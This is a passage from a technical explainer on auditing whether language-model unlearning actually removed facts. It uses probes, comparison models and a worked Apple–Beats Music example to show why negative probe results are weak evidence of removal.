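The vector can therefore carry any amount of information along $v$ without affecting the model's output. The proof shows that this is possible but doesn't show that unlearning methods exploit it. However, Reisizadeh and colleagues also recovered supposedly forgotten answers from intermediate layers on three benchmarks. For one unlearning method, linear probes had indicated success, but a more powerful readout found substantial leakage.

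Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, asked the narrower question of whether a model's vectors still indicate that a text belongs to the set to be forgotten. They split the information about membership into unlearned knowledge, found only in the original model, and residual knowledge, which both models share. Linear probes could still detect membership after all the major unlearning methods they tried. This doesn't show that the facts remain, because probes could also detect membership if the model treated forgotten topics differently, for instance by refusing to discuss them. The two sets of texts may also differ in wording. To account for this in a similar comparison of two sets, *Excess Separability* (2026) requires a baseline from the best classifier that uses only such surface differences.

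### Auditing one fact at one token

Suppose a developer has trained a 32-layer model to forget that Apple owns Beats Music. An auditor trains a linear probe to identify owners, using other companies as examples, and applies it to the vector at "Music" after a middle layer. Nothing earlier in the prompt mentions Apple.

If the probe ranks "Apple" first, the auditor should repeat the procedure on a model that never learned the fact, because "Beats" suggests headphones and iPods, which may be enough for a probe to guess the owner. If "Apple" doesn't rank first for the comparison model, the difference must come from the audited model's weights, since the prompt contains only the name. This supports the claim that weights at or below the probed layer still connect Beats Music with Apple. It doesn't show which layer holds the connection or whether the model uses it to answer. Patching could test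 whether the model uses it, but even without that test, a developer who tried to remove the fact has reason to think the removal failed.

A negative result is much weaker. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the probe finds the owner for 60% of the companies whose owner a model knows, and guesses it for 10% of those whose owner it doesn't know. If the auditor starts with even odds that the fact remains, a positive result raises its probability to

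$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.1} \approx 86\%$$

while a negative result lowers it only to

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.9} \approx 31\%$$

Even 31% may be too low, because the auditor measured the 60% on facts that nobody had tried to remove. Unlearning may have changed what this probe reads, which would make the probe miss surviving facts more often.

The fact might still be in the same vector, in a form that a linear probe misses. It might reach "Music" by another path and appear there only in a higher layer. Or the vector might only identify the company, and an MLP at "by" might look up the owner, as happened with newly learned facts in Gemma and Llama 3. The model might also store the fact in the other direction, so that a prompt about Apple's purchases brings up Beats Music. Finally, the fact may still be stored but hidden, either because the model failed to assemble the name in this prompt or because unlearning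 turned off an entity cell that recall depends on.

The model can state a fact if any one route to it works, so showing that one route fails doesn't show whether another works. Testing more places helps, but a five-token prompt in a 32-layer model already has 160 vectors to test, and each new wording or language adds more.

A negative result is more informative when the auditor can compare the model with a retain model, a copy trained without the fact, and check whether the two behave alike on many different tests. Developers of large models rarely have a retain model, because making one means repeating the training. Lee and colleagues found that they could rank 150 unlearned models in almost the same order without one (a correlation of 0.994), but no fixed score then corresponded to complete removal. An auditor without a retain model can therefore tell which of two methods removed more,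 but not whether either removed everything.
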